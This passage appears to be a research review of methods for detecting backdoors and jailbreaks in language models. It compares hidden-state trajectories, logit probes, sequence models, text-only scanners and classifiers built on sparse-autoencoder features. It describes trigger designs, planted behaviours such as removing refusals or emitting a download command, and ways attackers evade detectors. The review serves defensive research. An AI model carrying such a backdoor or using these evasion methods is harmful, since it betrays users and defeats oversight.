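Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, measure whether one direction dominates the changes between layers. They put the layer differences into a matrix with one row per step and compute its singular values, which show how strongly the rows vary along each of several perpendicular directions:

trajectory score = largest singular value ÷ sum of all singular values

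If two layers add the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1 and the score is 0.5. If a trigger stretches the first update to (3, 0), the singular values become 3 and 1 and the score rises to 0.75. The final detector also measures the distance from the average clean hidden state at the three layers that best separate the ordinary classes, such as positive and negative reviews. It therefore needs clean examples with class labels, and it is less obvious how to use it on a chatbot.

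The tests covered four models, including 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, on three text-classification tasks with four attacks. On average, the detector had an AUROC of 0.981 and missed 6.3% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. The best of three older detectors missed 32.5% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The new detector did much worse in some cases, missing 44% of film reviews with a grammatical trigger in BERT and 32% of those with a rare-word trigger in Llama. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the trajectory score and how much from the distance at selected layers.

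In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) use cosines to detect backdoors. The attacker changes the model's code so that a trigger word adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at one layer. For the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL, the detector computes three cosines at each of 36 steps between layers, one using all tokens, one their average and one the last token, which gives 108 features. It fits an isolation forest to these features on clean inputs. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an input as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest.

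The detector caught all 500 triggered prompts, with false alarms on 2.6% of 500 clean ones. For BLIP, a smaller model used here for image search, the detector used 12 features and caught 92.4% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. Deleting the word that contributed most to the anomaly cancelled 98.2% of the alarms for Qwen3-VL, so the method can also help find the trigger. This test favours the detector, though, because adding a vector at a single layer creates the kind of jump that the cosines measure. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the change over several layers. Training on poisoned data might also spread it, even if the attacker doesn't intend this.

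### All layers or the best layer?

Min and colleagues compared their detector with a version that reads only the third-from-last layer. These are the averages over all 14 backdoors in each model:

| Model | Attack success, one layer | Attack success, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
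| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers made a large difference only in Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer detector let through 70% of attacks that used one refusal backdoor and the full detector stopped them all. The single-layer detector did slightly better in Gemma-2 and raised fewer false alarms in every model.

The third-from-last layer is usually not the best one, and no study seems to compare a trajectory with the best single layer for every backdoor. But the third-from-last layer was the best for eight of the 56 backdoors, so the published results allow a small comparison. In those eight cases, the average attack success rate was 1.8% with the single layer and 3.3% with all layers, at a false-alarm rate of about 16% for both. The single layer was better in six cases, equal in one and worse in one. These few cases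 suggest that trajectories don't beat a well-chosen layer.

Combining layers can make a strong signal at one layer harder to detect. Suppose a model has 48 layers whose standardised scores vary independently. On clean prompts, D² then averages 48 with a standard deviation of 9.8. A backdoor that raises one layer's score by 4 standard deviations adds 16 to D², or 1.6 standard deviations of D². If it instead raises all 48 scores by 1 standard deviation each, it adds 48, or 4.9 standard deviations of D². Trajectories therefore suit backdoors that leave weak traces at many layers.

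Detectors that use the whole trajectory also seem harder to evade than those that use a single layer. In another experiment, an attacker who knew the detector trained three Llama-3 backdoors to keep its score, D, low on triggered prompts. At a medium setting, the attacks succeeded 15.5%, 2% and 0% of the time against the full detector. Against the single layer, they succeeded 97%, 98.5% and 35% of the time, even though the attacker had not targeted that layer specifically. At the strongest setting, one of the three evaded the full detector 76.5% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* argues that all detectors based on hidden states can be evaded in this way, because an attacker can imitate normal activations.

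### What labels would add

The detectors of Min et al., Hu et al. and Briglia et al. all learn from clean data alone, as does the older approach behind *TED++*. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), that older approach ranks other inputs at each layer by how close they are to the input being tested, then records the rank of the nearest one that the model puts in the same class. *TMT* (2026), which works on models that control robots, trains a network on clean data to predict each layer's update and measures the prediction error.

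A clean-data detector flags every unusual prompt. A probe trained on the same features with labels could learn which layers matter and, if its negative examples included inactive triggers, could learn to ignore the trigger's words. Min and colleagues trained several supervised classifiers on their layer scores for Llama-3, testing each on a type of attack left out of training. The best, a small neural network, lowered the average attack success rate from 9.4% to 5.6%. The gain is modest, perhaps because the scores measure how unusual each update is but not its direction. A labelled probe on the activation differences themselves would keep the direction, but it would have 131,072 weights to fit.

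A defender with labels can search for the best single layer, and so gains less from a trajectory. The labelled single-layer probes of Reese and colleagues were already nearly perfect on backdoors with an immediate reply, so backdoors with delayed replies would better test whether trajectories help.

### Evidence that fades before the last token

Most of these detectors read only the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how this can fail for jailbreaks. Doda trained small classifiers on the last hidden state to recognise harmful requests in three models, and the classifiers caught about 95% of new harmful requests. Wrapping the same requests in jailbreak templates lowered this to 72% for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 64% for OLMo. Larger classifiers didn't reliably help.

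Doda then applied the same classifiers to earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the original request could still be located in the prompt, and the classifiers detected all 279 at the tokens of the request. The score had dropped by the last token. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless questions that sound alarming.

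Modelling the sequence worked better. Doda reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful requests and one to harmless ones. Each assumes that the text switches between two unobserved states with different typical values. The score compares how well the two models explain the whole sequence:

score = (log-probability under the harmful model − log-probability under the harmless model) ÷ number of tokens

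This caught 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token classifiers had missed. It also reduced the false alarm rate on the alarming questions from 23–36% to 6–15%. The method is supervised, but its training data contained no jailbreaks.

A probe on the last prompt token could miss a backdoor trigger. The model can attend directly to the trigger's tokens while writing its reply, so the last prompt token doesn't have to carry the signal, especially if the bad behaviour comes late. Probes on earlier tokens can also fail. Suppose a trigger requires both the year 2024 and a request for code, and the prompt gives the year first. The hidden state at "2024" can't depend on the later request, so no probe at that position can tell whether the trigger is active.

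A detector can also follow the tokens of the reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, compute how much closer each hidden state is to typical harmful requests than to harmless ones. They average this over eight tokens and eight layers, leaving out extreme values, and smooth the result r(t):

p(t) = α × r(t) + (1 − α) × p(t−1)

If the smoothed score p stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, a second language model checks the text. With α = 0.3 and a threshold of 2.5, a single r of 10 followed by zeros gives p = 3 and then 2.1, so there is no check. A steady r of 4 starts a check at the fifth token. The full system stopped 95% of jailbreaks on average, with false alarms below 1.5%. For backdoors, smoothing would suit a long planted reply but could easily erase the signal of a one-word trigger.

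*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that a probe on a late hidden state detected triggers in AI agents' work with over 96% accuracy. But probes trained only on the text before the trigger also predicted better than chance which runs would contain it, so part of a high score can come from the context. The same check is needed whenever tokens are labelled by whether they belong to a triggered conversation.

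### Following a conversation turn by turn

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, looks for users who gradually steer a conversation towards a harmful request. The detector reads one layer at the end of each user message k, which gives a hidden state v(k), and measures how far it moves:

jump(k) = ‖v(k) − v(k−1)‖

path length(k) = jump(2) + jump(3) + … + jump(k)

It also uses the average jump, the change in jump size and the cosine between v(k) and v(k−1). A supervised classifier made of decision trees combines these five numbers with the hidden state. On 797 synthetic conversations, adding the five numbers raised the detection rate from 76.2% to 93.8%, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. In a later test with more varied data, the classifier still caught 87% to 93% of attacks using the five numbers without the hidden state, but its false alarm rate rose to between 57% and 74%.

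Conversation length may explain part of the gain. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features to rule this out, but the classifier could still recover it, because dividing the path length by the average jump gives exactly k − 1 at turn k. Training only on synthetic conversations also led to false alarms on 99% of real ones. After Kulkarni added real conversations to the training data, the best model caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set, with 2.4% false alarms.

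None of these conversations involved a backdoor. A trigger phrase in a single message would probably cause at most one jump, which could be hard to detect in a long trajectory. The method looks more promising for triggers that build up over several turns, though a defender would first have to compare conversations containing such triggers with harmless ones of the same length that change topic just as often.

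## Detecting triggers from logits, token probabilities or text alone

Probes on hidden states and trajectories need access to activations, but a customer may get only the reply, or the reply with probabilities for the most likely tokens. In principle, full logits are almost as useful as the last hidden state, but a list of the top 20 tokens contains very little of the same information. Detectors that read outputs can still be very accurate when a backdoor forces a fixed reply or switches off the model's refusals, because both effects show in the reply, but they often fail on other backdoors.

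### From the last hidden state to the reply

Write n for a token's normalised last hidden state, U for the output matrix and z for the logits, so that z = U·n. A linear probe on n computes w·n + b. To get the same score from the logits, one needs weights v, one for each vocabulary entry, that satisfy

Uᵀv = w

because then v·z = (Uᵀv)·n = w·n. If U has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

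v = U(UᵀU)⁻¹w

A model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state might have a vocabulary of 150,000. Its output matrix then has far more rows than columns and almost always has full column rank, so a linear probe on the full logits can match any linear probe on n.

Logits can't recover information the model has already discarded. Normalisation removes the length of the hidden state, and the last layer may have lost much of a signal that earlier layers held, as in Anthropic's sleeper agent. *Lazare, veni foras* is more encouraging, since its 96% accuracy came from a late layer in all three models, both for triggers in the user's request and for those in material the agent reads. But in the tests with triggers in that material, every positive example ended with the trigger's last token, so the probe may only have recognised that token.

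Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from all of them:

log-probability = logit − c, where c = ln(sum of e^logit over the vocabulary)

The constant differs between prompts, but it cancels out of the probe's score if the weights in v add up to zero. Such a v exists for every w unless some change in the hidden state raises all the logits equally. That change would leave every probability the same, so no detector could find it from the probabilities.

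Keeping only the top 20 tokens loses far more information. The differences between 20 log-probabilities determine the hidden state along at most 19 of its 4,096 dimensions, leaving at least 4,077 undetermined. The absolute values of the log-probabilities, and the fact that all other tokens are less likely, narrow this down only slightly. The top 20 tokens also change from prompt to prompt, so a probe can't simply assign a fixed weight to each position in the list.

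As a small example, take a model with two numbers in its hidden state and four tokens, A to D, whose rows in U are (2.5, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A trigger changes the second number from 1 to −1:

| What the detector reads | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Logits of A, B, C, D | 5, 4, 1, −1 | 5, 4, −1, 1 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.33, −1.33, −4.33, −6.33 | −0.33, −1.33, −6.33, −4.33 |
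| Top two tokens | A −0.33, B −1.33 | A −0.33, B −1.33 |
| Most likely reply | A | A |

The probe w = (0, 1) returns the second number. The formula gives v = (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), so the score is half the difference between the logits of C and D, which is 1 for the clean prompt and −1 for the triggered one. The log-probabilities give the same scores. Both prompts have the same top two tokens, so no detector could use that list to tell the prompts apart.

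Someone who sees only text can recover some of the lost information by sampling replies to the same prompt repeatedly. The trigger raises the probability of D from 0.2% to 1.3%. It would take about 226 replies to the triggered prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing D at least once, and more to tell the two rates apart reliably. That may be acceptable for auditing one suspicious prompt, but not for checking every request.

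Even with full logits, a fitted probe may not find the best v. A difference-of-means probe on logits is equivalent to a probe on n with the weights

w = UᵀU(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means of n. The factor UᵀU favours whatever affects the logits most. In the small example, it multiplies the first number's weight by 10.25 and the second's by only 2, so any irrelevant variation in the first number would do more damage. A defender who has the output matrix can avoid this by converting the logits back, with n = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz, and fitting the probe to n. Rounding can also hide a weak signal. In the 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

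### Ten near-certain tokens in a row

Published detectors tend to look for a particular effect on the reply instead of fitting a linear probe to the logits. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probability of the most likely token at each position, and flags an input when this probability exceeds 0.99 for ten tokens in a row. It can judge a single input, but only after the model has started to reply. It has no fitted weights, so it isn't a supervised probe.

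The method relies on repetition in the training data. Suppose 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same planted reply and training goes through the data three times. The model then sees the planted reply 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. It memorises the planted reply and predicts each of its tokens with near-certainty, whereas an ordinary answer has points where several continuations are plausible.

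Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the main planted reply was a command that downloads and runs a program. Average detection rates for each model and dataset ranged from 94% to 99.8%, and the detector also did well with two other planted replies. It added only 0.4% to the running time.

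The false-alarm rates were much less impressive, with averages from 1.4% to 18.6%. On general chat prompts they were about 4% to 6%. The highest average came from Qwen on a set of common-sense questions, and the researchers suspect that its original training data included similar questions.

False alarms could be more common in real use, because the tests stopped every reply at 50 tokens and real replies can be longer. Suppose each token of a normal reply has a 50% chance of having a probability above 0.99, independently of the others. A run of ten such tokens would then occur in about 2% of 50-token replies but in 38% of 1,000-token replies. Requiring a run of 15 would bring the rate for 1,000-token replies below 2%, but the detector would then miss any planted reply shorter than 15 tokens. It would probably also flag legitimate text that the model has memorised, such as a software licence.

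The assumption fails if the planted behaviour has no fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer to each one, and insecure code can take many forms. An attacker who wanted the model to give a particular message could also avoid fixed wording by training it on many paraphrases.

### Scanning whole models through their logits

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, use the same near-certainty to decide whether a model has a backdoor. They tested their scanner on the Llama 2 models from TrojAI's "call and response" round. In one of these models, for example, the trigger "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave" leads to a sentence about a suburb of Detroit. The scanner requires logits from the suspect model and from a clean one, but no trained classifier:

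1. Give both models only the marker that starts a text, and keep the 600 tokens whose probabilities differ most. This removes 98% of the vocabulary.
2. Put a common token before each of the 600, let the suspect model write 16 tokens, and keep the pairs that lead to at least five consecutive tokens with probabilities of 0.9 or more.
3. Vary each remaining candidate, for instance by changing capital letters or adding special characters, and measure how often the same reply comes back.

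The common token matters because many triggers begin with ordinary words. The model produced the trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages" when given "The books", but not when given only "The" or only "books".

The scanner gave all six backdoored test models higher scores than all six clean ones, for an AUROC of 1. A version that follows several possible continuations at once had an AUROC of 0.97, which means it ranked the clean model higher in one of the 36 pairs of backdoored and clean models. Twelve models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

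The search works because these models learned the trigger and the reply as one stretch of text, so the right first words can bring out both. Bhasin and colleagues say it would need major changes for backdoors that remove a model's refusals, since the replies then have neither fixed wording nor unusually high probabilities. They tested only the last step on such models, where it distinguished real triggers from jailbreaks that other people had found, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. Here they assumed that a real trigger's effect stays stable when a phrase such as "Be concise" is added. For the TrojAI models, part of their check had assumed the reverse, that an added phrase disrupts a real trigger. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect wouldn't know which assumption to use.

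BAIT, another scanner, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It starts a reply with each vocabulary entry in turn and looks for continuations that stay likely across many harmless prompts (Hasan and Hossain, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*). Its average AUROC on 153 models was 0.98. An attacker can evade it by training the model to use parts of the planted reply in normal answers.

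Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, trains a small neural network on logits to judge whether a whole model is backdoored. The method inserts each of 62,599 phrases from Google Books at two positions in eight clean texts, making about a million inputs per suspect model. For a sentence classifier, it records the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels. Few of the phrases will resemble the real trigger, but in backdoored models some still cause an unusual drop in the log-probability of the right label. The difference from clean models is visible in the lowest 0.01% of values.

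Lyu then summarises the values for each model with histograms and quantiles, so that models for sentence classification, question answering and finding names in text all have features of the same size. The classifier needs models already labelled as clean or backdoored, and the defender needs to know the right answer to every test input. The second requirement makes the approach hard to apply to a chatbot, because most prompts have many acceptable answers.

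Logits can also help identify a trigger after an attack. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a search for the input that produced a given set of logits. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the search took fewer than 1,000 steps to find the exact text of several planted triggers, rather than other strings with the same effect. It needs logits from a triggered input, so it could help a company that had recorded the logits of a suspicious reply, but not someone who has never observed the backdoor being triggered.

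### Testing whether an input removes refusals

Text alone can be enough to detect a trigger if the detector makes the backdoor's effect easy to see. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang et al., 2025) presents BEAT, which does this for backdoors that switch off refusals. BEAT places each incoming input after a fixed harmful request, such as a request for a program to hack a government database. The model still refuses that request when the input is ordinary, but becomes much more likely to comply when the input contains the trigger.

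The fixed request has to be harmful because a trigger of this type hardly changes the answers to harmless requests. Yi and colleagues put each of ten candidates to the model several times and choose the one with the most consistent replies, usually one the model reliably refuses.

For each input, BEAT samples ten replies to the combined prompt and cuts them to about ten words, since a refusal normally appears at the start. It compares them with ten stored replies to the harmful request alone. A separate language model turns each reply into a vector, and the score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the least total change needed to turn one set into the other:

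score = smallest possible sum of f(i, j) × [1 − cosine(reply i, reply j)]

Here f(i, j) is the share of reply i matched with reply j, and the shares for each reply add up to 1/10. Suppose all ten stored replies are the same refusal, and the combined prompt produces that refusal twice and compliant answers eight times. If the refusal and each compliant answer are 0.9 apart, the score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the combined prompt produced the same refusal all ten times, the score would be 0.

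BEAT classifies inputs and has no weights to fit. On 14 backdoored models, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose hidden states were inaccessible, its average AUROC was 0.996, and it had a detection rate of 100% at 5% false alarms for every model. It was less accurate on a trigger that consisted of a sentence structure, perhaps because adding text in front changes the structure. For that trigger, the AUROC was 0.937 with one harmful request and 0.965 with three. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 0.96, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

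BEAT probably can't tell active triggers from inactive ones. A trigger in a harmless question is inactive because the model has no refusal for it to suppress. But BEAT adds a harmful request of its own, which can activate the backdoor and raise an alarm. This alarm is strictly a false positive, though it would be useful to a defender who wants to find the trigger. The main tests put the trigger only in harmful requests, so they don't measure how often this happens.

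Li and colleagues tested BEAT on a different type of backdoor, in which any of the tokens "mn", "gogle" and "cf" changes the model's label for a film review or news article. The triggers worked every time, but BEAT's detection rate was between 0% and 2% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The low detection rate is unsurprising because the backdoor doesn't affect refusals. The AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.93, and the model with the highest AUROC had a detection rate of only 1%.

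BEAT also failed on the type of backdoor it was designed to detect when Li and colleagues tested it on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a Shakespeare-style quotation as the trigger. The detection rate was again at most 2%, and the AUROC was below 0.5 in four models and as low as 0.04 in one. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to weak safety training. This explanation clearly fits the smallest model, which complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger could remove few refusals. In one Qwen model, the failure may be due to the backdoor itself, whose success rate ranged from 4% to 56% across the survey's other experiments.

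Neither problem explains the result for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with safety training. In most of the survey's experiments, this model complied with about 80% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't. Yet BEAT had an AUROC of 0.74 and a detection rate of 2%. Yi and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a long trigger from the same published attack. The new test used only 50 triggered and 50 clean inputs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Defenders should therefore test BEAT on a backdoor planted in their own model before relying on it.

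### Feeding replies back as prompts

Hasan and Hossain propose a way to check a downloaded model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. They send it an ordinary prompt, use the reply alone as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contains many triggers, a reply may eventually include one, and the next reply then shows the planted behaviour.

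In one study, researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack category. Running twenty starting prompts, including requests for a joke and for help making coffee, on each model gave 120 chains. Of these, 23 set off a backdoor, a recall of 19.2%, and they exposed five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and that prompt already mentioned lost credentials.

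A low success rate per chain can still expose a model, because only one of many chains has to succeed. If each chain succeeded independently 19.2% of the time, 20 chains would expose the backdoor about 99% of the time. The 19.2% average is misleading, though, because the rates ranged from 0% for Gemma to 50% for Qwen. Llama and Phi-4 each had one success in 20 chains. If their true rate were 5%, another 20 chains would expose the backdoor only 64% of the time.

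The clean models produced two false alarms, so 92% of all alarms were correct. But both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama, which made it look more suspicious than the backdoored version, which produced only one alarm. The detector was a list of suspicious terms, and one false alarm came from a mention of surveillance cameras in a text about uses of AI. Stopping every chain after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. Hasan and Hossain chose this limit using the same results, so it needs a test on other models.

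The task was unusually easy because 80% of the training examples were malicious. Many attacks poison 1% or less of the data, which should make the text much less likely to reach a trigger. The triggers were also natural requests about passwords, files and bank accounts, which could plausibly come up in a conversation. A chain is much less likely to produce an arbitrary phrase like "Quartz ledger:" unless the model has memorised it. Microsoft's scanner is based on the assumption that models do memorise their triggers.

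*ICLScan*, another text-only method, reports nearly perfect detection in its own tests but did poorly in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison. According to Hasan and Hossain, it needs only 10 to 20 queries but assumes that the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for.

Chain-of-Scrutiny checks each input separately. It prompts the model to explain its answer step by step, then checks whether the explanation supports the answer. Hasan and Hossain cite detection rates mostly above 80%. The method depends on the model's ability to reason, and it would presumably miss a backdoor that also makes the model give a plausible explanation.

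### Which backdoors show in which outputs

How much access a defender needs depends on what the backdoor does. The table applies this to four examples:

| Planted behaviour | Full logits | Top 20 probabilities | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long fixed reply | Detectable as the model writes | Detectable from a run of near-certain tokens | Detectable if someone recognises the reply as out of place |
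| Compliance with harmful requests | Probably detectable before the first word, if the model normally refuses | Often detectable, because words that begin a refusal become less likely | Detectable with extra queries, but not reliably in small models |
| A wrong label | Detectable if the last hidden state separates triggered inputs from clean ones | Hard to tell from an ordinary confident answer | Detectable only by someone who knows the right label |
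| Insecure code | Detectable early only if the last hidden state carries the signal | Little to see until the code reaches the flaw | Detectable with a code checker once the flaw is there |

The first column describes what a linear probe could do with labelled examples. Published detectors that use logits or probabilities mostly concern fixed replies and simple classification tasks, so there is little direct evidence for the column's other entries. A useful experiment would take a backdoor with a delayed effect, such as insecure code, and fit one probe to the last hidden state and another to the logits of the same prompts. If both did badly while a probe at a middle layer did well, the defender would know that only activation access could help.

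For insecure code, top-20 probabilities are more useful when compared with a clean model's. Suppose the suspect model gives a probability of 0.9 to the token that begins the flaw, and a clean model gives it 0.05. The ratio of 18 is suspicious, even though neither probability is unusual alone. CleanGen, a defence, makes this comparison at every token and replaces suspicious tokens with the clean model's choice. Wang and colleagues turned it into a detector for fixed replies in Llama. Average detection rates on the three datasets were 71% to 94%, but false-alarm rates were 2% to 54%, perhaps because the two models were trained differently and so also disagreed on ordinary text. The clean model must also share the suspect model's vocabulary. Such a model is easy to get when the suspect is a fine-tuned open model, but a customer of a closed model usually can't get one.

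## Testing a probe on backdoors it was not trained on

A defender who plants a practice backdoor, or recovers one trigger, can often train a good probe for it, but the attacker's backdoor will usually be different. Whether the probe still works depends on how similar the hidden states are for the two backdoors. Backdoors with the same purpose often produce similar hidden states, even when their triggers have nothing in common. In the most direct test so far, probes transferred somewhat between backdoors with different purposes, but far too little for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms.

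### Same purpose, different trigger

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how far a trigger t moves the last token's hidden state at layer l:

shift(l, t) = average over prompts of [h(l) with the trigger − h(l) without it]

One study planted pairs of backdoors that all make a model comply with harmful requests. It measured the shift in activations for each backdoor as a difference-of-means direction on matched prompts, then compared the two shifts by their cosine. The triggers were the word "BadMagic", a random string of letters, two writing styles (the Bible and Shakespeare) and two sentence structures. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a style.

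A rough calculation shows what such a cosine means for a probe. Suppose the two shifts have the same length and hidden states vary equally in all directions. A difference-of-means probe for one trigger then separates the other trigger's prompts by d times the cosine. Starting from d = 3.475, which gives an AUROC of 0.993 on the original backdoor:

| Cosine between the shifts | AUROC on the new backdoor | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
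|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 87% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 79% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 54% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 10% | 2% |

With a cosine of 0.7, the AUROC still looks excellent, but at the stricter threshold the probe detects fewer than half as many triggered prompts as before.

Iwahana and colleagues warn that the similarity may partly reflect similar outputs, because every triggered prompt leads to a harmful answer. A detector could still use this similarity, but it would probably also flag ordinary jailbreaks.

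Their defence gives some further evidence that the backdoors share mechanisms. They planted a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. This also substantially reduced the success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Part of the effect could come from the extra refusal training, which might make the model generally more cautious. The defender also has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, as in ToxScreen.

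### A classifier trained on one backdoor and tested on others

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between different behaviours in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their "jailbreak backdoor" makes the model comply with harmful requests. Others make it refuse harmless requests, give a fixed reply, give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, or mislabel the sentiment of a text. A password lock makes the model refuse to help unless the prompt contains the password.

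Their classifier reads hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

h ≈ z(1)×d(1) + z(2)×d(2) + … + z(m)×d(m)

Each z(i) is the strength of one feature, and d(i) is the direction which that feature adds to the hidden state. The SAEs for these models have between about 16,000 and 131,000 features. To find the ones a backdoor uses, Mahmoud and colleagues run the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean original:

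Δ(i) = average over triggered prompts of [z(i) in the backdoored model − z(i) in the clean model]

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B (the jailbreak backdoor, the password lock and the fixed reply), they kept the ten features with the largest changes in either direction. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Random lists of ten would share about 0.005 features on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

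The overlap may still have little to do with triggers. Fine-tuning can change some features on every prompt, and if three similar fine-tunes change the same ones, these will appear on all three lists. Subtracting the change on clean prompts from Δ(i) would remove such features. The detection test doesn't have this problem, because it compares triggered and clean prompts in the same backdoored model.

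Mahmoud and colleagues trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the jailbreak backdoor's ten features. They then applied it unchanged to versions of the same model with other backdoors, using 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it for each backdoor. They compared it with a difference-of-means direction and a copy of Anthropic's defection probe built from 50 yes/no questions. The defection probe has two versions in their results, one apparently fitted to each backdoored model and the other reused from the jailbreak model.

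The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five non-jailbreak backdoors, calculated from the detailed results. The last column gives the average that Mahmoud and colleagues published for their SAE classifiers.

| Model | Random forest on SAE features | Defection probe | Defection probe, carried over | Difference of means | SAE classifier, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
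| Qwen3-14B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The published figures are mostly higher because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and, for each model, use whichever of two classifiers did better. A defender without examples of the new backdoor couldn't know which classifier to choose. With the random forest alone, the average AUROC is only 0.03 higher than with the carried-over defection probe, a small gain compared with the differences between backdoors. The random forest's AUROC was 0.90 for the password lock in Qwen3-32B and 0.21 for the fixed reply in Llama.

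If scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 4% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even at 0.79, the AUROC for Gemma-3-12B, it would catch only about 12%. Mahmoud and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for the best single SAE feature, but don't say how they chose it. If they chose it by its test results, a defender couldn't choose a feature the same way.

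The classifiers transferred poorly, but they were also weak on the jailbreak backdoor they were trained on. The random forest's AUROC averaged 0.76 on that backdoor, with a low of 0.60, and was only about 0.10 lower on other backdoors. The difference-of-means direction scored between 0.37 and 0.75 on the jailbreak backdoor, even though it also seems to have been computed from that backdoor. Reese and colleagues used the same formula on TrojAI's models and got a median of 0.993. The choice of layer may explain the gap, since public SAEs covered only three to seven layers per model. A fairer test of transfer would start with probes that are nearly perfect on the backdoor they were trained on.

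The defection probe's low average is harder to explain, given how well it worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with LoRA, but that is unlikely to be the cause, because Reese and colleagues found backdoors planted that way slightly easier to detect. Some of the scores are low because the probe separated the two classes well but ranked them backwards, as it did on the password lock in Llama, where its AUROC was 0.11. The reversal makes some sense there, because a password-locked model behaves oddly on clean prompts and the trigger restores normal answers. This doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.16 for the country backdoor in Gemma-3-12B.

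### Backdoors that leave the shared features alone

Detection can depend as much on how the attacker plants a backdoor as on what the backdoor does. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B twice, once by fine-tuning and once by editing the weights directly. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.76 for the fine-tuned version and 0.52 for the edited one. Every other method was also close to chance on the edited version.

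Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a backdoor that the model learns by generalising from indirect training examples. The training data pairs the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier years with dishes from various countries. The trained model favours Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, for instance naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The five shared features didn't respond strongly to this trigger. Only two features controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. They conclude that the shared features represent a general switch into another mode of behaviour, while this backdoor is a narrow bias about one subject. That is plausible, though they say the features' exact role is unclear.

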